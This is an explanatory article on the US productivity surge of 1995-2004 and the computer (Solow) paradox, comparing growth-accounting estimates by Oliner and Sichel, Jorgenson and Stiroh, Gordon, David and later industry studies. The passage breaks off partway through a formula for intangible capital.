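# The US productivity surge of 1995 to 2004 and the computer paradox

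## The computer paradox before 1995 and two early explanations

From 1995 to about 2004, output per hour worked in the United States grew much faster than it had in the previous two decades, and then growth slowed again. The surge began during a boom in business spending on information technology (IT), meaning computer hardware, software and communications equipment. Economists still disagree about how much of the surge the new IT caused. The disagreement grew out of an older puzzle. American firms had spent heavily on computers through the 1970s and 1980s, yet measured productivity growth had not risen. Economists call this the computer paradox, or the Solow paradox, after the MIT economist Robert Solow.

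"You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," Solow wrote in "We'd Better Watch Out", an article of July 12, 1987. According to the economic historian Paul David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), the remark was offhand, but economists almost immediately began to treat it as the leading puzzle of the late twentieth century.

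The remark had force because productivity had grown slowly since 1973. Two Federal Reserve economists, Oliner and Sichel (2000), reported in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* that output per hour in nonfarm business rose 1.43 percent a year from 1974 to 1990 and 1.61 percent a year from 1991 to 1995. David, using an earlier release of official statistics, put growth in 1988–96 at only 0.83 percent a year, 2.25 percentage points below the pace of 1950–72. The two sets of figures cover different years, and Oliner and Sichel's include a large revision of the national accounts from October 1999. Some of the weakness that worried people in the mid-1990s therefore probably reflected flaws in the earlier data, but most of it was real. In both sets of figures, growth was roughly half the rate of the 1950s and 1960s, or less.

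### The accounting behind the argument

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more capital for each hour of work, which is called capital deepening, because the workforce becomes more skilled, or because the same labor and capital produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labor and capital combined, measures the last of these. If an office buys faster machines for its typists, that is capital deepening. If it reorganizes the work so that the same typists produce more letters on the same machines, TFP rises. Economists can't observe TFP growth directly, so they calculate it as the output growth that remains after accounting for inputs. It therefore includes measurement errors as well as gains from better methods.

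Growth accounting, a method that Solow himself pioneered in 1957, splits the total:

growth of output per hour = the sum over capital types of (income share × growth of that capital per hour) + labor share × growth of labor quality + TFP growth

The result depends largely on the income shares. In a competitive economy, a firm keeps buying an input until the last unit adds only as much revenue as it costs, so the input's share of income also measures how strongly output responds to it. If computers earn 1 percent of all income, a 10 percent increase in the stock of computers raises output by 0.1 percent.

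No firm reports the income from its computers separately, so Oliner and Sichel estimate it from the return the machines must earn. They assume that all capital earns the same net return, about 4 percent in 1997. That year, a personal computer also lost about 30 percent of its value to depreciation and another 34 percent to falling computer prices. To be worth buying, it therefore had to earn a gross return of 68 percent a year, or about $680 on a $1,000 machine.

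A computer bought in 1995 was a different product from one bought in 1985, so statisticians use quality-adjusted prices to measure the stock of computers. If a machine twice as powerful sells for the old price, they record the price as having halved. In Oliner and Sichel's example, a new Pentium computer has twice the power of an older 486, so each 486 counts as half a Pentium. The stock of hardware therefore measures computing power rather than the number of machines, which is why it can grow by 20 or 30 percent a year. Under this method, a better chip counts as TFP growth for the firm that makes computers and as more capital for the firm that buys them. The buyer's TFP rises only if the machine adds more to output than its share of income implies.

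### Too few computers to matter

Oliner and Sichel first took up the paradox in 1994. They later wrote that this work had found no puzzle, because computers were too small a part of the capital stock to have done much for growth and expectations had been unrealistic.

In their updated figures for 1991–95, the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year, but hardware accounted for only about 1.4 percent of nonfarm business income. Hardware therefore added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to output growth (0.17 × 0.014 ≈ 0.0024). At that income share, the stock would have had to grow by about 70 percent a year to add one full point.

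Software and communications equipment raise the total, though not by enough to change the picture. For the two slow periods Oliner and Sichel divide the growth of output per hour as follows, in percentage points a year (the parts do not add up exactly, because of rounding):

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.43 | 1.61 |
| Capital deepening, IT | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| of which computer hardware | 0.26 | 0.22 |
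| Capital deepening, other capital | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Labor quality | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| TFP | 0.40 | 0.57 |

IT accounted for nearly a third of growth in both periods, so computers did appear in the statistics, but they did not speed growth up. Hardware's share of income rose from 1.0 to 1.4 percent between the two periods, while growth of the hardware stock fell from about 31 to 17 percent a year, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

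The result does not depend much on details of measurement. Oliner and Sichel's earlier work left out custom software and used a narrower measure of the computer stock. They judged that a better measure would have raised the contribution of computers somewhat without changing the conclusion.

A more serious difficulty is the assumption that computers earn only a normal return. Any benefits beyond that, to their owners or to other firms, would have shown up in TFP, which was the weakest part of the record. By David's long-run measure, TFP grew about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 but only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. David accepted that computers were a small part of the capital stock but thought this did nothing to explain the collapse of TFP growth. Oliner and Sichel gave a good explanation of why computers had not lifted growth, but they do not claim to explain why growth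 had fallen. Their method traces the slowdown of the 1970s to a drop in TFP growth that it cannot explain.

Some economists suspected that computers had held growth back for a time. Michael Kiley, also at the Federal Reserve, added a disruption cost to the accounts for every new computer firms installed, and found that computers had subtracted 0.34 of a percentage point a year from growth in 1974–84 and 0.27 in 1985–98. Oliner and Sichel thought these costs too large. Kiley's model implies that spending on training, support and upkeep would drop sharply once the investment boom ended, but they thought even mature computer systems need constant care.

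### The electric motor and the delayed payoff

David argued in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that the productivity gains from computers were late, as those from electricity had been. Computers and electricity are both general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Firms gain little from such a technology while they fit it into old ways of working, and those ways take decades to change. David's evidence came from American factories.

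Until late in the nineteenth century, most factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working. A breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire plant.

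Manufacturers first made the least disruptive change, replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and keeping the shafts. At one Connecticut textile mill in the 1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Manufacturers then adopted group drive, in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. This arrangement typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even a large fuel saving barely lowered them.

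The big gains came with unit drive, which put a separate motor on every machine. Without the shafts, manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. David and Wright (2003) note in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that many of the new factories had a single story and that materials moved through them faster and more reliably. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor, told fellow engineers that factories with electric drive often produced 20 to 30 percent more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Devine takes the figure from a summary of manufacturers' own reports, and the firms that switched early may well have been those with the most to gain.

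Unit drive was much better, but most factories waited until the 1920s to adopt it. It needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines around the motor, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products. Cheap power from electric utilities became widely available only in the 1910s. David and Wright put most weight on the old factories, which still worked and did not pay to scrap. The investment boom of the 1920s gave firms the occasion to build new ones.

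David dates Edison's first central power stations to 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors made up less than half a percent of the mechanical horsepower in American manufacturing. Their share was about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and in Devine's figures it reached 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. TFP in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades before 1919. David and Wright report that it then grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, a surge that began about forty years after the first power stations. David also showed algebraically that a cost-saving technology raises TFP growth the most only after it has spread past the halfway mark, which factory electrification had reached by 1919.

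Electricity's contribution to the 1920s surge is less certain than the dates suggest. The evidence for it is that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and output per unit of capital improved most where electrification had gone furthest. But mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, which pushed employers to keep and train better workers. David and Wright themselves call a purely technological explanation inadequate. The forty-year delay is therefore only a rough guide to how long electricity took to raise productivity.

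By David's measure, American business in the late 1980s was about as far along with computers as factories had been with electricity around 1900. Computers provided 0.56 percent of the services of all business equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. Firms also used computers much as the first electric factories had used motors. Many added personal computers but used them as terminals for their existing mainframes, so they paid for both systems without reorganizing the work.

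The transition could also depress measured productivity. A firm that retrains its staff and redesigns its procedures is building intangible capital, meaning lasting assets with no physical form. David points out that the national accounts include the wages and other costs of this work but leave the resulting asset out of output, so the firm looks less productive than it is. Later economists built this idea into the productivity J-curve. Some at the time suspected more broadly that official figures missed much of the output of services, but David calculated that the shift toward such hard-to-measure industries could explain only about 12 percent of the slowdown.

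Critics doubted that the timetable of electrification applied to computers. Jack Triplett, an economist who specialized in price measurement, objected that computer prices were falling far faster than electricity prices ever had. David replied with estimates for computer services, meaning hardware and software together, whose price fell 7.9 percent a year in 1987–93, against 7.0 percent for electricity in 1899–1948. David conceded that this compared six years with half a century. In 1892–1902, the decade he thought more comparable, electricity prices fell only 1.3 percent a year. His better reply was that the pace of the transition depends on how hard it is to change everything around the machine, including retraining the workforce, and not on the price of the new input.

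### What to expect after 1995

By Oliner and Sichel's reasoning, IT would add more to growth as soon as firms built up their stocks of equipment faster or the equipment earned a larger share of income, without a period of reorganization first. The gain would appear as capital deepening. Their reasoning did not imply that a surge would come. If the growth rate and income share of hardware had stayed at their 1991–95 levels, it would have kept adding a quarter of a percentage point to growth.

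David's argument implied that the gains would appear in TFP, and more in the wide range of industries that use computers than in the few that make them. The growth-accounting studies of 2000 could look for that difference. David was much less definite about timing. Gordon (2000), in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*, reads the 1990 article as predicting that the benefits would eventually arrive, and the revival after 1995 seemed to confirm this prediction. David described himself as a cautious optimist and thought a strong recovery of TFP growth might well come, but he denied that the history of the dynamo could forecast one or show anything more than that people had been disappointed in computers too soon.

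That makes the argument hard to refute, and it also means a surge in 1995 would not have been strong evidence for it. By David's own measure, computers had not yet reached the halfway mark, because he extrapolated their share of equipment services to somewhat under 38 percent in 1997. He dates the microprocessor to about 1971, and forty years after that would be about 2011.

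## The surge of 1995 to 2000 and the dispute over its cause

From 1996 to 1999, output per hour in nonfarm business grew 2.66 percent a year, a full percentage point faster than in 1991–95. Business investment in computers more than quadrupled in real terms over the same years. By late 2000, several economists had estimated how much of the gain came from IT, and most of the estimates were fairly close. They disagreed about what caused the rest of the gain and whether the gain would outlast the boom.

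### How cheaper computers raise productivity

IT raises output per hour in two ways. When chip and computer makers become more efficient, their TFP rises, which raises TFP in the whole economy in proportion to their size. Firms that buy the cheaper machines increase their output per hour through capital deepening.

Both routes depend on how fast computers get cheaper. In *Raising the Speed Limit*, Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) reported that computer prices fell by nearly 28 percent a year in 1995–98, compared with 15 percent in 1990–95. They linked the faster decline to semiconductors, where the product cycle had shortened from three years to two.

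A faster price fall also raises the return a computer must earn. A personal computer had to earn a 68 percent return in 1997, half of which only made up for its falling price. If prices had been falling by 15 percent a year, 49 percent would have been enough. Each dollar's worth of computers therefore has more weight in the accounts when prices fall faster. Oliner and Sichel estimated that hardware's share of income rose from 1.4 percent in 1991–95 to 1.8 percent in 1996–99, while growth of the hardware stock doubled to 36 percent a year. Hardware's contribution to annual output growth therefore rose from a quarter of a percentage point to about 0.6 of a point (0.36 × 0.018 ≈ 0.0065).

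But these returns are an assumption. If firms bought too many computers during the boom, the machines added less than the accounts imply, and TFP growth elsewhere was correspondingly higher.

### Where two-thirds of the pickup came from

To measure the gains from making IT, Oliner and Sichel divided nonfarm business into chip makers, computer makers and everyone else. They inferred TFP from prices. If chip prices drop steeply while the prices chip makers pay for their inputs hold steady, the makers must be getting more efficient to stay in business. On this reasoning, TFP in chip making grew 45 percent a year in 1996–99, about twice the rate of 1991–95. Chips made up only 0.9 percent of the value of nonfarm business output, but TFP growth in chip making added about 0.4 of a percentage point a year to TFP growth in the whole sector.

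Prices can also fall because demand is weak, and the crises in Asia and Latin America in 1997–98 probably depressed demand for chips. But weak demand should have reduced profits, and Intel's average profit margin rose from 20 percent in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99. This supports Oliner and Sichel's explanation, although they acknowledged that one company's margin is limited evidence.

Their February 2000 paper divides the pickup in productivity growth between 1991–95 and 1996–99 as follows (the parts do not add up exactly, because of rounding):

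| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Use of IT (capital deepening) | 0.46 |
| TFP in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| TFP in making other chips | 0.11 |
| TFP in the rest of nonfarm business | 0.32 |
| Other capital deepening | 0.04 |
| Labor quality | −0.13 |
| Total pickup | 1.05 |

Oliner and Sichel's headline claim that IT accounted for about two-thirds of the pickup comes from the first two lines: 0.46 + 0.26 = 0.72, or 69 percent of 1.05. The share depends on what one counts. About 60 percent of chips went into computers, and including the rest, which the claim leaves out, raises the share to 79 percent. Labor quality held growth back, so the positive items add up to 1.19 points, and 0.72 is only 60 percent of that. Since 1995, output measured by adding up incomes had also grown about half a point a year faster than output measured by adding up spending.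 If the income measure was the better one, the pickup was larger and IT's share of it probably smaller.

The 0.32 figure is the important one for the argument that computers, like electric motors, raise productivity only after a delay. It covers TFP in the industries that mostly use computers, where Paul David's reasoning implied the gains would appear. But TFP is a residual, and nothing in the accounts connects this part of it to computers.

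Internet commerce was an obvious possible cause of the surge, so Oliner and Sichel made a rough estimate of its effect. They took a generous figure for online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online saved 10 percent of the resources, based on a comparison of book and CD prices online and in stores. The saving came to about $15 billion in a sector producing $7 trillion, or 0.2 percent of output. Spread over four years, that is well under a tenth of a percentage point a year.

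### A second estimate, and why the hardware figures differ

Jorgenson and Stiroh reached much the same result from a broader set of accounts. They found that growth in output per hour rose from 1.37 percent a year in 1990–95 to 2.37 percent in 1995–98. Capital deepening added 0.49 percentage points to the increase and TFP added 0.63, while labor quality subtracted 0.12 because falling unemployment had drawn less productive workers into jobs.

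Jorgenson and Stiroh estimate that computer hardware added 0.46 of a percentage point a year to output growth in 1995–98, less than Oliner and Sichel's 0.58 for 1996–98. Their estimate is lower mainly because they count as output the services that people get from their own houses, cars and appliances, which makes business computers a smaller part of the total. In an earlier draft they put the figure at only 0.36, partly because they assumed that new machines took a year to become productive. They later dropped that assumption.

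Karl Whelan, at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated 0.82 by assuming that most computers stay fully productive until firms retire them, which makes the computer stock about a third larger. Oliner and Sichel thought this too high but acknowledged that their own figure might be 0.1 or 0.2 too low. The three estimates differ because of definitions and measurement, but all rose sharply after 1995.

Michael Kiley's figures were negative because, during the investment boom, the disruption costs he attributed to new computers outweighed the output of all those already in place. Oliner and Sichel report that in his model computers would eventually add about half a point a year, once the boom ended. His estimate therefore implies that the benefits of computers were delayed.

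Jorgenson and Stiroh also found little sign of spillovers, meaning gains in the industries that use IT beyond the normal return on the equipment. Nearly 80 percent of computer investment in the early 1990s went to trade, finance and other services. Since 1958, TFP had grown by about 1 percent a year in trade but had fallen by about 0.2 percent a year both in services and in finance, insurance and real estate. They thought mismeasured output might explain part of the poor record in services.

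This is weak evidence about the surge itself, because the industry data stop in 1996. Jorgenson and Stiroh's data for the whole economy run to 1998 and suggest the opposite. TFP outside the IT-producing industries contributed 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in 1990–95 and 0.55 in 1995–98. The increase accounts for more than two-thirds of the rise in total TFP growth, and it hardly changes if software and communications equipment prices are assumed to have fallen much faster. It could reflect spillovers from IT or progress unrelated to computers, and Jorgenson and Stiroh said they could not tell which without newer industry data.

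### Gordon's case that most of the economy had not revived

According to Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, Solow's first published acknowledgment that the paradox was obsolete appeared in an article by Louis Uchitelle in the *New York Times* of March 12, 2000. Gordon accepted that productivity growth had revived but argued that the paradox still held for most of the economy.

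Gordon first made this case in a June 1999 working paper, *Has the "New Economy" Rendered the Productivity Slowdown Obsolete?* He estimated that the lasting part of productivity growth had risen by about 0.3 percentage points, and that computer manufacturing accounted for all of the increase. Oliner and Sichel replied that the October 1999 revision of the national accounts had made this result out of date. With the revised data, Gordon's method gave a lasting increase of about 0.5 points, leaving 0.2 for causes other than computer manufacturing. Oliner and Sichel did not dispute his estimate of computer manufacturing's contribution, which was close to their own.

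Gordon's later paper instead contrasts all durable manufacturing, about 12 percent of the private economy, with the other 88 percent. The figures below come from the version that the Centre for Economic Policy Research issued in November 2000. The abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version gives the same main results. Output per hour grew 1.35 percentage points faster in 1995–99 than in 1972–95. Gordon attributed 0.54 points of this increase to the business cycle and 0.81 to a faster trend.

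He separated the two by looking at how employers behave in a boom. When sales rise unusually fast, firms are slow to hire, so output per hour jumps for a while. Even after hiring catches up, hours rise by only about three-quarters as much as output. So if output is 2 percent above its trend, output per hour ends up about half a percent higher than it would otherwise be, and that gain disappears when output returns to trend.

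To apply this, Gordon needed to know the trend. For earlier decades he assumed that output had been on trend in certain quarters, the last of them at the end of 1995, and drew the trend between them. He had no such quarter after 1995, so he tried different rates of trend growth and kept the one that best explained the actual movement of hours. Unemployment had fallen from 5.6 percent to just over 4 percent, and he judged that 0.6 of a percentage point of that fall could last. In a comment printed with Jorgenson and Stiroh's paper, he reported that this choice mattered little. Treating the whole fall as temporary made the cyclical effect 0.10 larger, and treating it all as permanent made it 0.12 smaller.

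Gordon then repeated the calculation without durable manufacturing:

| Percentage points a year | Private nonfarm business | Excluding durable manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour, 1995–99 | 2.82 | 2.05 |
| Cyclical effect | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Trend growth, 1995–99 | 2.28 | 1.43 |
| Trend growth, 1972–95 | 1.47 | 1.19 |
| Pickup in trend | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Price measurement and labor quality | 0.19 | 0.19 |
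| Capital deepening | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| TFP in making computers and their chips | 0.29 | none |
| TFP left over | 0.00 | −0.28 |

Outside durable manufacturing, the trend picked up slightly, by 0.24 percentage points. Changes in how statisticians measured prices, together with labor quality, accounted for all but 0.05 points of that. Since these industries had bought most of the computers, Gordon concluded that either their TFP growth had slowed or the return on their computers had been almost zero.

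The −0.28 is the least reliable number in the table. Gordon took the 0.33 for capital deepening from Oliner and Sichel's figures for all nonfarm business and used it unchanged for the smaller group of industries, so it does not measure what those industries installed. The near-absence of a trend revival is better supported, but it depends on the cyclical adjustment. Before that adjustment, growth of output per hour outside durables was 0.86 percentage points above its old trend. Gordon found no cyclical effect within manufacturing, where neither capacity use nor growth of hours had picked up, so he assigned the whole effect to the rest of the economy. This removed 0.62 of the 0.86 points.

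### Fixed time and diminishing returns

Gordon also suggested why computers might add so little. Computing power was growing exponentially, but its users had the same number of hours in the day and the same brains, so each further gain in speed did less for them. His computer in 2000 had 60 times the speed and 100 times the memory of the one he bought in 1983. By the quality-adjusted price index, he was working with nearly 30 times as much capital, yet he could not type or think any faster.

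Gordon's main example was word processing. The big improvement came early, when writers no longer had to retype a whole page to change a sentence. Screens that showed the page as it would print were a smaller advance, and he saw little improvement in the latest version of Microsoft Word except that beginners found it easier to learn.

He concluded that the greatest benefits of computers lay a decade or more in the past, whereas David argued that they were still to come. He argued that electric motors had spread slowly because the early ones were expensive and worked badly, while computers had worked reliably from the start. The first commercial mainframe dated from 1951, so the technology was already almost fifty years old, and airlines, banks and insurers had put their heaviest calculations on mainframes in the 1960s and 1970s.

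Gordon looked beyond anecdotes to the demand for computers, which had become less responsive to falling prices. A 1 percent fall in price went with a rise in the quantity bought of about 1.96 percent in 1972–87, 1.19 percent in 1987–95 and 1.11 percent in 1995–99. Computers' share of spending had barely risen since 1987. If the internet had opened up valuable new uses, firms and households should have responded to each fall in price by buying more computing power than before.

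He thought much online activity replaced something people already did, or moved sales from one firm to another. Booksellers such as Barnes and Noble were spending heavily on websites to defend themselves against Amazon. Catalog retailers still had to print and mail their catalogs after paying for a website.

The argument is persuasive for a person at a keyboard but less so for a warehouse or an airline, where computers can work without anyone watching them. Gordon granted that machine tools, robots and the processing of bank statements were exceptions, and he thought automated machinery had helped durable manufacturing. The demand evidence also does not establish how much firms would eventually gain by reorganizing around computers, since a firm can reorganize without buying more computing power. David had expected the late gains to come from this kind of reorganization.

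### How much of the disagreement was real

Gordon's results differ from Oliner and Sichel's partly because the two studies compared the boom with different earlier periods. Oliner and Sichel used 1991–95, when output per hour grew 1.61 percent a year. Gordon used the whole period since 1972, when the trend was 1.47 percent. Oliner and Sichel's own figures for 1974–95 also average 1.47 percent, and using that baseline raises their pickup from 1.05 to 1.19 percentage points. Most of the remaining difference from Gordon's 1.35 points arises because he measured growth from the last quarter of 1995 to the last quarter of 1999 and got 2.82 percent, while they got 2.66 percent.

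The longer base also lowers the contribution of total capital deepening, which is 0.33 in Gordon's table compared with 0.50 in Oliner and Sichel's. Non-IT capital deepening had been stronger before 1990, so it slowed relative to the longer period and offset part of the gain from IT.

The cyclical adjustment matters more. Measured against the longer base period, Oliner and Sichel's figures imply that TFP growth outside the production of computers and their chips rose by about 0.52 percentage points. Gordon's estimate of the cyclical effect is almost the same, at 0.54 points. He treated the gain as a by-product of the boom, whereas Oliner and Sichel recorded it as greater efficiency across the rest of the economy.

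The two sides hardly disagreed about the role of IT. In his comment on Jorgenson and Stiroh, Daniel Sichel pointed out that Gordon had taken his figures for capital deepening and computer production from Oliner and Sichel's paper. Sichel saw broad agreement that IT had been a key driver of the pickup in actual productivity growth, but no agreement on how much of the pickup was permanent. Oliner and Sichel had not tried to separate trend from cycle because they thought it too difficult in the middle of an expansion. Sichel added that economists might not know the answer until after the next recession.

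## What happened after 2000, and why growth slowed

The recession that Daniel Sichel was waiting for came in 2001. Technology shares had collapsed and firms had cut back sharply on IT. Yet output per hour grew even faster than before, when it should have slowed if either the boom or IT investment had been driving it. In March 2004, official statistics put growth in 2000–03 at 3.8 percent a year, later revised to 3.4 percent, compared with about 2.5 percent in 1995–2000 (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh 2007, *Explaining a Productive Decade*).

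Their accounts for nonfarm business run to 2006 and include two corrections for the business cycle. In a boom firms use their workers and machines harder, which raises measured TFP, but they also divert effort to installing new equipment, which lowers it. The table gives contributions in percentage points a year (the parts may not add up exactly, because of rounding):

| | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
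|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.86 |
| Capital deepening, IT | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| Capital deepening, other capital | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Labor quality | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| TFP in making IT | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| TFP in the rest of nonfarm business | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Net effect of the two cyclical corrections | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

This evidence weakened the cyclical explanation. Harder use of workers and machines added 0.13 of a point a year to productivity growth in 1995–2000, but installing equipment subtracted 0.11, so the boom explains almost none of the pickup. The cycle also had less to explain. Gordon had applied the cyclical explanation mainly to the rise in TFP growth outside IT production, and with revised data and a wider definition of IT production, that rise was only 0.21 of a point. His view could still be partly right if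 some temporary gain faded after 2000 and something else replaced it.

The case that IT drove the late-1990s pickup in productivity growth looked stronger than before. Making and using IT together contributed 1.84 percentage points a year, up from 0.74, an increase slightly larger than the whole pickup. After 2000 the contribution dropped to 1.12 points, yet productivity growth rose. The additional growth came from total factor productivity outside IT production, where Paul David had expected the delayed gains from computers. Economists could not tell from national totals whether computers had caused it, so they turned to data on individual industries.

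### Did the industries that used IT speed up?

In *Investing in Information Technology* (June 2001), Kevin Stiroh, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared productivity growth in 1987–95 and 1995–99 across 61 industries. He reported that growth had sped up in 38 of them, and in eight of the ten broad sectors they belong to. To look for a link with computers, he sorted the industries by IT's share of their capital stock in 1995. Most of the acceleration came after that, so fast growth was less likely to have caused the IT spending, though firms may have invested because they expected to grow.

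Weighted by employment, productivity growth rose by 3.66 percentage points in the two industries that made IT, by 1.37 points in the 26 that used it most and by 0.13 points in the other 29. A boom could produce this pattern only if it happened to favor the heavy users of IT. *Information technology and the U.S. productivity revival* (Stiroh, 2001), a longer study published in a journal in 2002, traced virtually all of the national acceleration to industries that made IT or used it intensively.

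Most of the heavy users were in services, which economists had long regarded as stagnant. Jack Triplett, the critic of David's timetable, and Barry Bosworth, his colleague at the Brookings Institution, studied 54 industries, 29 of them in services. Bosworth and Triplett (2003), in *Services Productivity in the United States*, found that output per worker in services grew 2.6 percent a year in 1995–2001, 1.8 percentage points faster than before. Growth in output per worker in goods production rose by only 0.5 points, to 2.3 percent. TFP growth in services rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent a year. Triplett and Bosworth (2004), in *Productivity in the U.S. Services Sector*, calculated that services supplied 73 percent of labor productivity growth after 1995 and 80 percent of the contribution from IT capital.

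These figures seem to contradict Gordon, who had found no TFP revival outside durable manufacturing. Part of the conflict comes from adding industries together. In Bosworth and Triplett's accounts, the TFP contributions of all 54 industries add up to 1.58 points a year after 1995. Services contributed 1.20 points and the two machinery industries that include computers and chips contributed 0.51, which together exceed the total because the remaining goods industries made a negative contribution. Subtracting IT production from the national total leaves a small remainder, in which the losses of some industries hide the gains of others.

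The rest of the conflict is about data. Bosworth and Triplett measured output by adding up incomes, and that measure grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster in 1995–2001 than the one based on spending. They also thought changes in how prices were measured explained part of the improvement in health care and some other services. The revival in services was probably real but somewhat smaller than they estimated.

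They also used their accounts to test whether computers gave more than a normal return. Industries with more IT had faster growth of output per worker (a correlation of 0.26), but IT intensity had almost no correlation with TFP growth (0.05). This is what one would expect if computers were ordinary capital that had become very cheap, and it is evidence against large spillovers, at least by 2001.

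### Wal-Mart and the six sectors

The McKinsey Global Institute, McKinsey & Company's research arm, was more doubtful about IT. Solow chaired the advisory committee for its study, and Bosworth and Triplett were members. *US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001) attributed nearly all of the acceleration to six of 59 sectors: retail, wholesale, securities, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. The other 53 accounted for most of the increase in IT intensity but contributed a net 0.01 of a percentage point to the 1.33-point acceleration.

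That result is a net figure. Of the 53 sectors, 28 added a combined 0.47 of a point and 25 subtracted 0.46, so the gains were less concentrated than the net figure suggests. Bosworth and Triplett gave the same reason in answer to Gordon.

The institute's case studies are more informative. In 1987 Wal-Mart had 9 percent of general merchandise sales and was about 40 percent more productive than its competitors. By the mid-1990s it had 27 percent of sales and a productivity lead of 48 percent. Rivals copied its very large stores, warehouse logistics, purchasing, electronic exchange of orders with suppliers and wireless barcode scanners, and raised their productivity by 28 percent between 1995 and 1999. Some of these innovations needed computers and some, such as the large stores, did not. Almost half of the measured productivity jump in general merchandise came from richer and more confident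 shoppers buying more expensive goods.

Drug wholesalers automated their warehouses with barcodes, scanners and picking machines, mostly using IT that existed before 1995. The internet made a large difference in the securities industry, where online trades went from almost none in 1995 to about 40 percent of retail trades by the end of 1999. The same front-line staff could handle ten times as many trades online. But the soaring stock market accounted for half of the industry's productivity jump.

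Hotels and retail banks also spent heavily on IT, but their productivity growth slowed. Banks bought an average of two personal computers per employee between 1995 and 1999 and collected customer data that they had not yet put to good use. Across all industries, McKinsey Global Institute found practically no correlation between the acceleration in IT capital per worker and the acceleration in productivity.

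Stiroh found a clear link because he compared industries by how much of their capital was already IT in 1995, whereas McKinsey looked at how much faster they added IT afterwards. Industries that already used IT heavily had larger productivity gains on average, but a late rush to buy computers, some of it to avoid the date problem expected in 2000, did little by itself. The case studies fit David's account of the factory fairly well, since the equipment raised productivity when firms also changed how they worked. They add to his account that competition made firms change.

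### The contrary evidence from manufacturing

A later study of manufacturing found much weaker effects. In *Return of the Solow Paradox*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) followed 387 industries from 1980 to 2009 and measured IT intensity by the share of computers in each industry's investment. In industries one standard deviation above the average in IT intensity, output per worker grew roughly 10 percent more per decade than in the average industry. Computer makers accounted for almost all of this difference. Without them, the advantage of IT-intensive industries peaked at a few percent in the late 1990s, shrank after 2001 and disappeared by 2009.

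Computer spending may be a poor guide to how much IT a factory uses, because much IT is built into other machines. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also used 1988 and 1993 surveys covering 17 advanced technologies, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Heavy users of these technologies raised output per worker faster than others in the 1980s and 1990s, but their advantage stopped growing after 1999.

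They were more troubled by the source of the gains. From the 1990s, the output of IT-intensive manufacturers fell relative to that of other manufacturers, and output per worker rose only because employment fell even faster. If IT cuts an industry's costs, that industry's sales should grow.

This is good evidence against a broad computer revolution in factories. It is weaker evidence about the surge as a whole, since shops, wholesalers and financial firms made most of the gains that Triplett and Bosworth measured. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledged that IT might be transforming other parts of the economy, but they cited Stiroh's earlier work as a sign that the gains of the 1990s had not been confined to services.

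### Why growth held up until 2004

One explanation for the strong productivity growth after 2000 is that investments made in the late 1990s raised productivity after a delay of the kind David had described. The study *Information and communications technology as a general-purpose technology* found American industry data consistent with this explanation.

Oliner and colleagues used data on 60 industries for a different test of whether the spending boom had produced a delayed payoff. If it had, the industries that took part in the boom most should have shown one. Industries that were IT-intensive in 1995 did have a lasting advantage, as their productivity growth rose by 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than growth elsewhere between 1988–95 and 1995–2005. But IT intensity in 2000 did not predict which industries would speed up after that year.

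Gordon had suggested in 2003 that the cause was savage cost cutting after the profit boom ended. Oliner and colleagues tested this by measuring how far profits fell as a share of each industry's output between 1997 and 2001. Over the next three years, in the half of industries where profits had fallen most, hours worked grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than in the other half, and output per hour grew about 3 points faster. Output growth differed much less between the two halves, so demand probably does not explain the result. They found no similar pattern after the profit squeeze of 1989–91.

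Workers were also moving toward industries with higher output per hour. In one version of the industry accounts, this shift explains nearly all of the further acceleration after 2000, since average growth within industries did not change. Neither this shift nor staff cuts could be relied on to continue. A firm can cut its spare staff only once, and if it cuts too many people it has to hire again.

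A third possibility was that the official figures had the timing wrong, because they leave most intangible capital out of output. Oliner and colleagues had no direct measure of this capital up to 2006, so they inferred it from IT. They assumed that firms use the two together but shift toward whichever becomes relatively cheaper:

growth of intangible capital = growth of IT capital + 1.25 × (growth in the cost of using IT − growth in the cost of using intangible capital)

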